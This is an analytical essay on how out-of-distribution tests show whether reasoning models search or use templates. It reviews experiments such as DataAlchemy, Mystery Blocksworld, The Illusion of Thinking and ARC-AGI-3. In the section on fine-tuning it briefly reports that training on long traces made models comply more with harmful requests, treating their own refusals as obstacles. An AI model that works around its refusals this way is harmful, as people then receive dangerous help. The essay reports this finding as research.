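An out-of-distribution test gives a model problems that differ in a stated way from its training problems. It requires only questions and answers, so outsiders can run it on a model whose trace is hidden. It can also help show whether the model found an answer by searching or recognised it from training, which editing a trace does not settle. However, a model can fail because the test was unfair, or pass because a shortcut still worked.

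### Building the test

The first requirement is a task that a program can generate and check exactly. Take an invented game in which the player starts with two red tokens and one blue token and needs two gold ones. There are three legal exchanges:

- two red tokens for one gold
- one red and one blue for one green
- one green and one red for two gold

A player who takes gold at once is left with one gold and one blue token and no further exchanges to make, but a player who makes a green token first gets both gold tokens on the second exchange. A program can generate thousands of such puzzles, find the smallest number of exchanges that solves each one, and replay a model's answer to check that every exchange is legal. This check accepts any valid solution, and a model is unlikely to pass it by guessing, whereas it could guess the answer to a yes-or-no question half the time.

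The tester then writes down the training range, because "unfamiliar" has no clear meaning without it. For a model they trained themselves, the range might be puzzles with two to six exchanges, colour names and rules written as sentences, in which taking gold early is never a mistake.

Next, the tester changes one property at a time.

| Property | In training | In the test | What to hold constant |
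|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2–6 exchanges | 8, 12 and 16 exchanges | Number of options at each turn |
| Combination of rules | Rules 1 and 2 together, rules 2 and 3 together | Rules 1 and 3 together | Depth and each rule's wording |
| Format | Rules as sentences | Rules as a table | The puzzles themselves |
| Names of symbols | Red, blue, green | Invented words | The puzzles themselves |
| Structure | Taking gold early works | Taking gold early leads to a dead end | Depth and number of rules |

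Changing two properties together can make a model seem to generalise better or worse than it does. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to cross grid maps without falling into lakes. One model, trained on maps of up to 6×6 squares, averaged 58% on larger maps, which looks like fair generalisation to size. But on some of those maps, the start and goal were close enough to fit inside a small map. On 7×7 maps where they were further apart than in any training map, the model scored 7%.

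Finally, the tester adds matched controls for the shortcuts that a model is most likely to have learned. In the token game, the obvious shortcut is to take gold whenever possible. This works when the player starts with four red tokens and one blue, because the player can make the first exchange twice, but it fails with two red and one blue. Both puzzles have the same rules and need at least two exchanges. If a model scores 95% on puzzles of the first kind and 20% on puzzles of the second, it has mostly learned this shortcut, and its average of 57.5% would hide this.

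A tester can also check that the test is solvable with the information the model had, either by giving people the training examples and a few test problems or by writing a simple program that uses only that material.

### The DataAlchemy experiments

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied shifts like these to models whose training data they controlled completely. They concluded that written reasoning works on problems close to the training data but breaks down under even moderate shifts.

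In Zhao and colleagues' environment, DataAlchemy, each problem is a string of letters followed by one or more operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. If a problem asks for F1 and then F2, the trace contains the intermediate result NCCY, and the answer is CCYN. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on such problems, and also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

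| Shift | Trained from scratch | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| New pairing of known operations | 0.01% | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| One operation new, or both | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 or 5 letters after training on 4 | 0% | | |
| One operation after training on two | | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations after training on two | | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | | 32.3% | 10.0% |
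| 30% noise in the question | | 1.1% | 0.2% |

The figures are the share of outputs that were exactly right. Some of the zeros are uninformative, because neither a model nor a person who had seen only F1 could know what F2 does. Some of the format shifts have a similar problem. One replaces a letter with a noise token, which F1 cannot shift because it has no place in the alphabet. Another deletes a letter, which changes the string's length as well as its format.

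The new pairings are a fairer test. In one experiment, models trained on F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1 were tested on F2–F2. They wrote the intermediate step correctly every time but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models following the most similar pairing from training.

Conversely, models trained on F1–F2 and tested on F2–F1 got every answer right and every trace wrong. These two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could keep applying F1–F2. Checking only the answers would have shown perfect generalisation. When Zhao and colleagues paired F2 with a new operation that reverses the string, so that order did matter, the score on the swapped pair was zero. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many positive results for models that answer directly may be artefacts of benchmark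 design, and equivalent combinations are one way this can happen. A tester without access to traces therefore needs to check that each new combination gives a different answer from the combinations in training.

The strongest evidence for Zhao and colleagues' view is that, after fine-tuning, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B solved every problem that required two operations but none that required one. A model that had learned to carry out operations one by one should find the shorter problems easier, so these models seem to have learned a two-step template instead.

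The theory in the paper is less persuasive. It gives an upper limit on the average error on test problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one problem, *n* is the number of training examples, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a pairing never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*. Since no error can exceed *B*, the formula is correct but allows both perfect generalisation to that pairing and complete failure.

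Zhao and colleagues also found that the model quickly learned the new pairing when it made up about 15 in every 100,000 examples in further training. They regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. It could equally mean that the model already had the separate operations and only had to learn that they could occur together.

### Whether small models say anything about large ones

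The blogger Goedecke objected in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. In Goedecke's view, reasoning appears only in models large enough to keep track of several possible solutions, so there is little reason to expect the results to hold for models with 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters.

In the current version of the paper, which Zhao and colleagues published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters failed in much the same way, so the original failures were not just due to size. But the larger pretrained models had first been fine-tuned for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format, which could make almost any model rigid. The results show what narrow fine-tuning does to a large model, but they give little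 evidence of what the same model could do beforehand or what it would learn from reinforcement learning on varied problems.

There is also evidence that small models can do better. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Some examples were single facts, like a country's capital, and others linked two facts. The model was almost perfect on combinations of relations it had never seen together when the training examples included the intermediate entity, but failed on them when the examples left it out.

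The difference may be due to variety in the training data. Yao and colleagues used hundreds of relations, while the DataAlchemy models learned from one to three pairings, and training on so few pairings does little to make a model learn the operations as separate parts. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found a similar effect in image generators. With the total number of training images fixed, accuracy on new combinations rose when the images covered more combinations, but not when there were more images of each. Image generators are a different kind of model, so this result is only suggestive.

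Goedecke's other main objection seems stronger, at least for the question of search. He calls DataAlchemy problems computation because each has only one correct next step, so the model never has to choose between options or go back after a mistake. Search requires executing steps reliably, but a perfect score on DataAlchemy would not show that a model searches. A poor score mainly shows that it cannot execute steps in new arrangements. The token game avoids this problem because a player can make a legal exchange that ruins the position.

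Goedecke also complains that the paper has no human comparison, since people also rely on templates and struggle outside their own fields. A human comparison matters for claims about "real" reasoning, but for someone who wants to know how a model will behave on new problems, it is mainly useful for checking that the problems are fair.

### Conditions under which fine-tuning generalises

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) found that fine-tuning on demonstrations can make models generalise, but that a tester can easily miss it. Researchers often expect such fine-tuning to make models memorise and reinforcement learning to make them generalise.

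Researchers trained the base model Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long traces from a larger model, all ending in correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but gains on other subjects were small and some scores had fallen. The researchers continued for eight passes. Scores on several unrelated tests dipped early in training, then rose above their starting levels. Accuracy went from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Someone who tested the model only during the dip would have concluded that the training did not generalise.

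The most relevant result for search comes from Countdown, the arithmetic game that Gandhi and colleagues used. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 20,000 Countdown problems, with traces full of failed attempts and checks. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 14.7% to 41.7%, although Countdown teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Training the base model instead on mathematics problems with only the final worked solutions raised its score to just 17.0%. Something about trying, checking and backtracking seems to have carried over from Countdown to the AIME problems.

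That is encouraging for the view that models can learn a reusable procedure, but better selection could also explain it. The base model already knew a lot of mathematics, and the Countdown traces may have taught it to work longer and check more, so it more often reached solutions it was already capable of finding. Results for other models fit this explanation. InternLM2.5-20B, which was larger but initially weaker at reasoning, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3% on the AIME after the same Countdown training. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of different sizes on the mathematics traces, the smallest (1.7 billion parameters) gained little or got worse. It also kept writing long responses, which they interpret as copying the surface features of reasoning.

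Training on long traces also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training strengthened a habit of working around obstacles, and that the models then treated their own refusals as obstacles. If so, part of what generalised was persistence, which is useful on a hard puzzle but undesirable when a request is harmful.

In the grid experiments, performance depended heavily on the form of the training data. Neuhaus and colleagues used the same 1,000 training maps throughout. On larger maps with the start and goal further apart than in training, a model trained on answers alone scored 7%. A model trained on traces that gave the coordinates after each move and explained the choice of move scored 83%. Including every shortest solution to each training map raised this to 91%.

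Even these models generalised only narrowly. The model trained on logs of A*, the search algorithm that Valmeekam and colleagues also used, scored 89% on ordinary larger maps but 17% on larger maps whose shortest routes went in all four directions. Adding 1,000 maps of this kind to the training data raised the score to 55%. These winding routes also tend to be longer and to require more searching, so their structure may not be the only reason for the lower score. A stricter test would compare maps on which A* has to examine the same number of squares.

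### How reinforcement learning recombines skills

Reinforcement learning is closer to how developers train commercial reasoning models. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, using 24 string operations and 10 ways of passing results from one step to another. They first fine-tuned a model on correct traces, then used reinforcement learning that based the reward only on the final string.

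In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 83% to 98% on familiar three-operation chains and from 22% to 55% on new ones. A tester who used only familiar chains would have missed most of the improvement.

Practising operations in combination helped more than practising them separately. A model fine-tuned on three-operation chains got 4.8% of new four-operation chains right. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, while reinforcement learning on three-operation chains instead raised it to 42.6%. The results were best when the chains used in reinforcement learning did not overlap with those used in fine-tuning, perhaps because the model then had to find solutions it couldn't copy.

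It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in the first place. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it helped a model solve problems with three to five parts, but only if fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Without them it brought no improvement, although the model could already do each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found strong gains on individual mathematical skills and weaker gains on combinations of them. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where problems needed a new kind of strategy.

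On balance, these experiments support the view that reinforcement learning makes a model better at combining things it can already combine a little. They do not show that it creates a general search process. Kong and colleagues' chains specify which operations to apply, so the model has no alternatives to explore. A tester should also check which combinations appeared at every stage of training, because a few two-part examples in fine-tuning could change the result.

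### Telling gradual decay from collapse

Accuracy usually falls as problems get deeper, and people often cite this as proof that a model has no general procedure. But any procedure that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on longer problems. If each step goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the answer, then the accuracy on a problem with *n* steps is

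accuracy = (1 − e)^n

A model that uses the same procedure throughout, with a 2% error rate at every step, has an accuracy of 0.98^6 = 89% on 6-step problems, 78% at 12 steps and 36% at 50. The table compares it with an invented model that learned a template for problems of up to six steps.

| Steps | Constant 2% error | Template for up to six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 6 | 89% | 89% |
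| 7 | 87% | 12% |
| 12 | 78% | 1% |
| 50 | 36% | 0% |

The two models perform identically within the training range. To tell them apart, a tester can estimate the error rate per step from problems of up to six steps, use it to predict accuracy on longer problems, and compare the prediction with the results. A constant error rate gives a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of accuracy against the number of steps. The second model falls far below that line at seven steps, as if the seventh step failed 86% of the time and each of the first six failed 2% of the time. With 200 problems at each length, the margin of error around the predicted 87% accuracy at seven steps is about 5 points, so the test can easily detect such a fall but not a small change in the error rate.

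Neuhaus and colleagues found both patterns. Every map in this experiment was 10×10, and in training the start and goal were at most five squares apart horizontally and at most five vertically.

| Training data | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 69% | 43% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coordinates and explanations | 89% | 74% | 75% | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| A* logs | 96% | 89% | 85% | 63% | 56% | 46% |
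| Coordinates and explanations, every shortest solution | 95% | 89% | 92% | 89% | 81% | 79% |

The model trained on answers alone already did poorly at a distance of five, but it fell from 43% to 1% exactly where the training range ended. The others lost little or nothing at that boundary and declined more slowly beyond it. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites another collapse at the boundary. After researchers added more deeply nested phrases to its training data, the language model T5 learned to parse them correctly only up to the depth of the added examples.

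It also helps to test problems that are shorter than any in training. Zhao and colleagues suggest a formula for how accuracy depends on length, which for a model that is perfect at its training length *L*₀ becomes

accuracy = exp(−(L − L₀)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly accuracy falls. This curve is symmetrical, so a problem that is one step too short is as hard as one that is one step too long. Compounding errors predict that shorter problems are easier. The fine-tuned models that failed on a single operation therefore cannot have failed because errors accumulated.

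The comparison should count every operation the procedure performs as a step, and the number of operations may grow much faster than the depth of the solution. If a puzzle offers two options at every turn, a full search to depth 6 examines 126 states after the start, and a search to depth 12 examines 8,190. With a 2% error rate per state and every mistake fatal, a perfectly consistent search would succeed only 8% of the time at depth 6 and almost never at depth 12, so accuracy plotted against depth would appear to collapse. The comparison also depends on how many mistakes the model corrects. Catching half of them would lower its effective error rate to 1% and raise its accuracy on a 50-step problem from 36% to 61%.

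A real collapse can also come from the token limit rather than a failure to generalise. A model that writes 400 tokens for each state it examines and has a limit of 32,000 tokens will stop after 80 states, however good its procedure is. Raising the limit should move this kind of collapse to harder problems, while a collapse caused by the training range should stay where it is. Researchers who train their own models can also extend the training range while keeping the token limit fixed.

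A gradual decline in accuracy does not establish that a model is searching, either. A model that applies a good heuristic at each step, without considering alternatives, will also make occasional mistakes, and its accuracy will decline smoothly too. The matched controls have to rule out this possibility.

### When the training data are secret

Developers of commercial models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot specify the training range. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* points out that high performance on a supposedly new combination might mean only that the combination was in the training data. Outsiders can reduce this risk in three ways.

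Testers can invent new rules and explain them in the question, as in the token game. Before giving the model whole puzzles, they should ask it to apply each rule once. If it can't, a failure on the full puzzle may only mean it misunderstood the instructions. Familiar rules with small changes are especially useful, because a model that relies on memory will tend to follow the original version. For example, they could reverse one of the exchanges in a well-known puzzle so that the standard solution no longer works.

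Testers can write a new puzzle generator and keep it private. Published benchmarks often come with the software that produced them, and a developer can use it to create unlimited training problems without copying any test questions. Testers should also generate new puzzles for each model, because questions sent to a commercial service may end up in later training data. They can publish the generator after testing so that others can check it.

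Researchers can test a model on problems written after its training cutoff, such as those from a recent mathematics competition. This ensures that the model has not seen the exact problems only if the published cutoff covers all stages of training and the model cannot look things up online. New competition problems may also closely resemble old ones. Comparing scores on recent problems with scores on older problems of similar difficulty gives some idea of how much memory helps.

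Even with these precautions, the tester does not know how far the test is from the training data. A developer may have trained the model on thousands of kinds of generated puzzle, some with the same structure as the test under different names. The token game is a small Petri net, a mathematical model of exchanges that computer scientists have studied since the 1960s. A good score on the game would show that the model can solve these puzzles, but not whether it worked out a method or recognised the structure.

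*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* argues that a model can agree with a rule on every case in a finite benchmark and still depart from it on infinitely many more complex ones, so even a perfect score is no evidence that the model learned the rule. Any finite set of results does fit more than one rule, but the conclusion goes too far, because results can favour one explanation over its rivals without proving it. No physical system, including a person with a pencil, can follow a rule to unlimited depth. The argument is still a good reason to claim success only over a stated range, such as token puzzles of up to 16 exchanges.

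### Inferring search from accuracy, token counts and thinking time

An outsider can usually measure a closed reasoning model's accuracy, count its tokens and change how long it may think. These tests are most informative when the puzzles differ in how much searching they require but have solutions of the same length.

Suppose two sets of token puzzles both need three exchanges, but the player has two options at each turn in one set and four in the other. A full search would examine up to 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states in the first set and 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 in the second. If the model writes each state down, its token count should rise steeply, perhaps as much as sixfold. A model that recognises the solution should need about the same number of tokens for both. A search that drops bad options early will show an increase somewhere in between.

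Higher token counts can also mean that the model is confused, as on Palod and colleagues' unfamiliar mazes. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, responses tended to be longest when performance was worst, and got shorter as the model improved. A rising count is therefore better evidence of useful search when accuracy holds steady than when it falls. A low count doesn't rule out search, because the model may search without writing out the steps. The tester should also report solved and unsolved puzzles separately, since one failed attempt that runs to the token limit can dominate an average.

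More thinking time should help a model that searches, at least until it has explored everything relevant. But it would also help a model that guesses whole solutions and checks them. If each guess is right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* guesses is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent guess has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 5% for one guess, 40% for 10 and 92% for 50. Accuracy that rises with thinking time is therefore weak evidence that a model is doing anything more organised than guessing repeatedly.

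Varying a puzzle's depth can help distinguish blind guessing from the use of information about the puzzle. In a puzzle with four options at each turn and only one solution, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/64 at depth 3 and 1/4,096 at depth 6. To have an even chance of success, a guesser needs about 44 attempts at depth 3 and about 2,800 at depth 6. If a model maintains its accuracy at depth 6 with only three times as many tokens as at depth 3, it must be using information about the puzzle to avoid most of the wrong paths, either through a search with good evaluations or through a heuristic that goes almost directly to the solution.

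| Result on a closed model | Explanation it counts against | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy whether or not taking gold early works | The gold-grabbing shortcut | Search, or a better heuristic |
| Gradual decline far beyond familiar depths | A template of fixed length | Search, or a heuristic applied at every step |
| More tokens when there are more dead ends, with accuracy unchanged | Immediate recognition | Search, repeated guessing, or extra checking of puzzles that look hard |
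| Higher accuracy with more thinking time | An answer fixed at the start | Search, repeated guessing, or selection by outside code |

Outside code is hard to rule out because a developer's "high effort" setting might generate several traces and choose among their answers. A tester who sees only the final answer and a total token count can't tell this from one longer trace.

Better selection is even harder to rule out, because developers of closed models rarely give access to the base model. An outsider might therefore have good evidence that a commercial model solves unfamiliar puzzles by something like search, but not know whether it learned to do so through reinforcement learning.

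## What out-of-distribution tests show about released models

### Planning problems with scrambled names

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with arbitrary words for the actions and relations, so "stack a on b" might become "xob a b". The legal moves and shortest solutions stay the same. A planner (ordinary software that searches for a sequence of actions) does equally well on both, but a model that depends on familiar wording does worse on Mystery Blocksworld.

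Before reasoning models, the best language models solved 57.6% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 4.3% of the same problems with the words changed. In September 2024 o1-preview, the first public version of o1, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), a blog post, treats the improvement on the renamed problems as strong evidence of general reasoning. Its author had previously cited failures on these puzzles as some of the best evidence against it. The improvement shows that o1-preview was not just matching familiar sentences. But it still scored 45 points lower on the renamed problems than on the ordinary ones, and the problems were small, with at most five blocks.

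Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They gave each model the formal rules, once with the original names and once with random strings in their place, and used a program to check every plan.

| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
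|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

After renaming, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, solved only 6% fewer, so it relied little on the names. It may still have recognised the puzzles. In its readable reasoning, it consistently identified four of the eight renamed domains from their structure, including Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, but it never identified the other four.

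Gemini lost a net seven of 104 solved tasks in the domains it recognised and seven of 141 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its scores should have fallen less in the recognised domains. However, Corrêa and colleagues treat Gemini's readable reasoning as its trace, although according to Google's guide, the API returns only a summary of the model's reasoning. Gemini may have recognised more domains than appear in the summaries, which weakens the comparison.

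High scores on these tasks don't require search, either. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This works from any starting arrangement and doesn't require considering alternatives, and the test accepted any valid plan, however long. Gemini solved every task in Spanner, a domain with repetitive solutions. On Sokoban, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, it solved 15 of 45 tasks with the original names, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. This pattern suggests that Gemini relies more on good methods for particular kinds of problem than on one general search. Floortile is an exception. Its robots can also trap themselves, by painting tiles they need to cross, yet Gemini solved 25 tasks and the planner 21.

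Renaming can also cause failures unrelated to planning. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, 40 Blocksworld problems and gradually changed the names in them. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them changed, and the extra failures were malformed or impossible actions. With only 40 problems, the size of the drop is uncertain. But a model that confuses meaningless names will write bad plans however well it searches, so success on renamed puzzles is stronger evidence that a model doesn't depend on wording than failure is evidence that it doesn't search.

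### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a test that kept the wording of puzzles and increased their size. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
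- **Checker Jumping:** swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks, as in Blocksworld.

Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size, usually with 25 attempts at each size. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles grew, but their reasoning became shorter near the size where accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Providing the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises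 beyond a certain level of complexity.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, and blamed the design of the experiment. Models sometimes stopped partway through long Hanoi solutions and wrote that the pattern continued. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted those cases as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models used under 5,000 tokens to write one that solved the 15-disk puzzle. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for a firm result.

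The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Apple dropped the impossible sizes from its revised paper. But most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

The objection about output length is weaker. At Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. In its reply, Apple adds that the first error in an eight-disk solution came at around move 40 of 255. These lists contained illegal moves, whereas stopping early to save space would only have left them incomplete.

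The program also doesn't settle much about search. It shows that the models knew the algorithm, but they could have remembered it, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook example of recursion. The puzzle also hardly tests search, because a simple rule determines each move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models a rule in which the position of the last 1 in the binary move number determines which disk to move. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so the second-smallest disk moves. The researchers also shuffled the disks' labels to prevent models from using memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, even though the task no longer required any search.

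Compounding errors could explain much of Apple's Hanoi result. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate, it should solve about 3% at nine disks, where the solution is twice as long, and 25 attempts would all fail nearly half the time. Such mistakes are avoidable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports success at about a million steps, the length of a 20-disk solution, though with a system built around language models rather than one model writing one trace.

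Of Apple's results, the one on River Crossing is the strongest evidence against a general search process in the models of early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. It usually made a mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because the web has fewer examples of River Crossing. A general search process should not need those examples, since the puzzle is small enough to explore fully.

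### Later reruns and harder puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, which removed most of the pressure on output length, but the model still struggled with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

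On River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles can be solved by repeating a simple routine, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Solving them therefore need not show remarkable generalisation. Gemini used the most tokens and had its lowest success rates on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much searching a puzzle needs.

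Newer models keep working at higher levels of difficulty than older ones, but the level at which they fail varies by puzzle. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logical satisfiability problems up to level six, while most of the others failed from level three. Yet it failed at level four of Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. These uneven results are easier to explain if the models use different methods for different puzzles than if they differ in a single general ability.

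Utsho and colleagues interpret an abrupt collapse in performance as a sign of heuristics, because they expect a model with a real algorithm to decline gradually. But each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves in the solution, so compounding errors alone could cause an abrupt decline even in a model that follows the correct algorithm.

Apple's finding that reasoning shrinks on very hard puzzles has partly held up. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote an average of 21,186 tokens on easy instances of the puzzle Galaxies and 5,402 on hard ones, none of which it solved. On the hard instances of another puzzle, Keen, it wrote 40,030 tokens and also solved none. Token counts can't show whether a search that ended early ran into a limit or the model gave up and guessed.

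Results from 2026 show how quickly such limits can change. In April, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of the 200 puzzles they were given from each of its benchmarks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50 very hard Sudokus, 13 of 50 hard mazes and all 50 puzzles of a third kind, called Snowflake. It reached the output limit in 14 of its 23 Sudoku failures and returned a grid that broke a rule in only three. The objection about output length was weak against Apple's results, but it would explain most of these Sudoku failures.

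A random guess has practically no chance of completing a hard Sudoku, so these successes require either search or very good deduction. They don't show that the method is general, since Anthropic could have trained Claude on large numbers of Sudokus. Claude scored much lower on mazes, even though the usual algorithms for them are simple, which is some evidence that its ability depends on the kind of puzzle.

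### What the readable traces added

Shojaee and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 for most of their experiments because outsiders could read these models' traces, unlike those of OpenAI's o-series. They extracted the complete solutions that appeared in Claude's traces and checked each with a simulator.

On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, it tended to write wrong solutions first and a correct one later. On the hardest puzzles, its reasoning traces contained no correct solution, which rules out the possibility that it found one but failed to submit it. The answers alone could not have ruled this out.

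We would expect the pattern on medium puzzles from either a search or repeated guessing. Telling them apart would require checking whether later candidates avoid the mistakes of earlier ones. The prompt also affected what the traces contained, because it told the models to write out the full list of moves for every solution they considered. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles the models tended to skip this and go straight to the final list, so there may have been few candidates to examine at the sizes where accuracy collapsed.

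Much of the dispute did not depend on the traces. The first wrong move was located in the submitted answers, and the flaw in River Crossing was found mathematically. The traces were more useful in Corrêa and colleagues' planning experiments, where even Google's summaries of Gemini's reasoning showed that the model recognised puzzles whose names the testers had scrambled. Without those summaries, a reader could easily have assumed the puzzles were unfamiliar to the model.

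### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, makes puzzles unfamiliar by withholding the rules. The model enters a game-like environment and must discover what its actions do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* says that ARC Prize divides the 135 environments into public, semi-private and private sets. People can solve all of them. The benchmark also measures how many actions the player needs.

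At first, even the strongest models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private set. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Raschka contrasts this with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because the test conditions also changed. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, a provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes the official scorecard as estimating that Sol would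 score around 30% with that kind of harness. It is therefore probably fairer to compare 99.9% with 30%, or 62.7% with 7.8%, and either comparison still shows a large improvement.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If "none" really turns hidden reasoning off, preserving that reasoning cannot explain the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% in the bottom row. Access to more of the game's history probably explains most of it. Astra could then also solve nearly everything without a hidden trace, so even a complete raw trace from the other runs might reveal little about how it does so. This is plausible because Astra can work out a lot without writing and could still write visible notes during the game.

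Little is known about how OpenAI prepared Astra for these games. In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. ARC Prize does not say in its report whether OpenAI trained Astra on the public environments or on similar games of its own. The semi-private set protects against memorising the exact games, but not against extensive practice on similar ones. The score is therefore good evidence that Astra can handle new puzzles of this type, but it is unknown how much they differed from what it was trained on.

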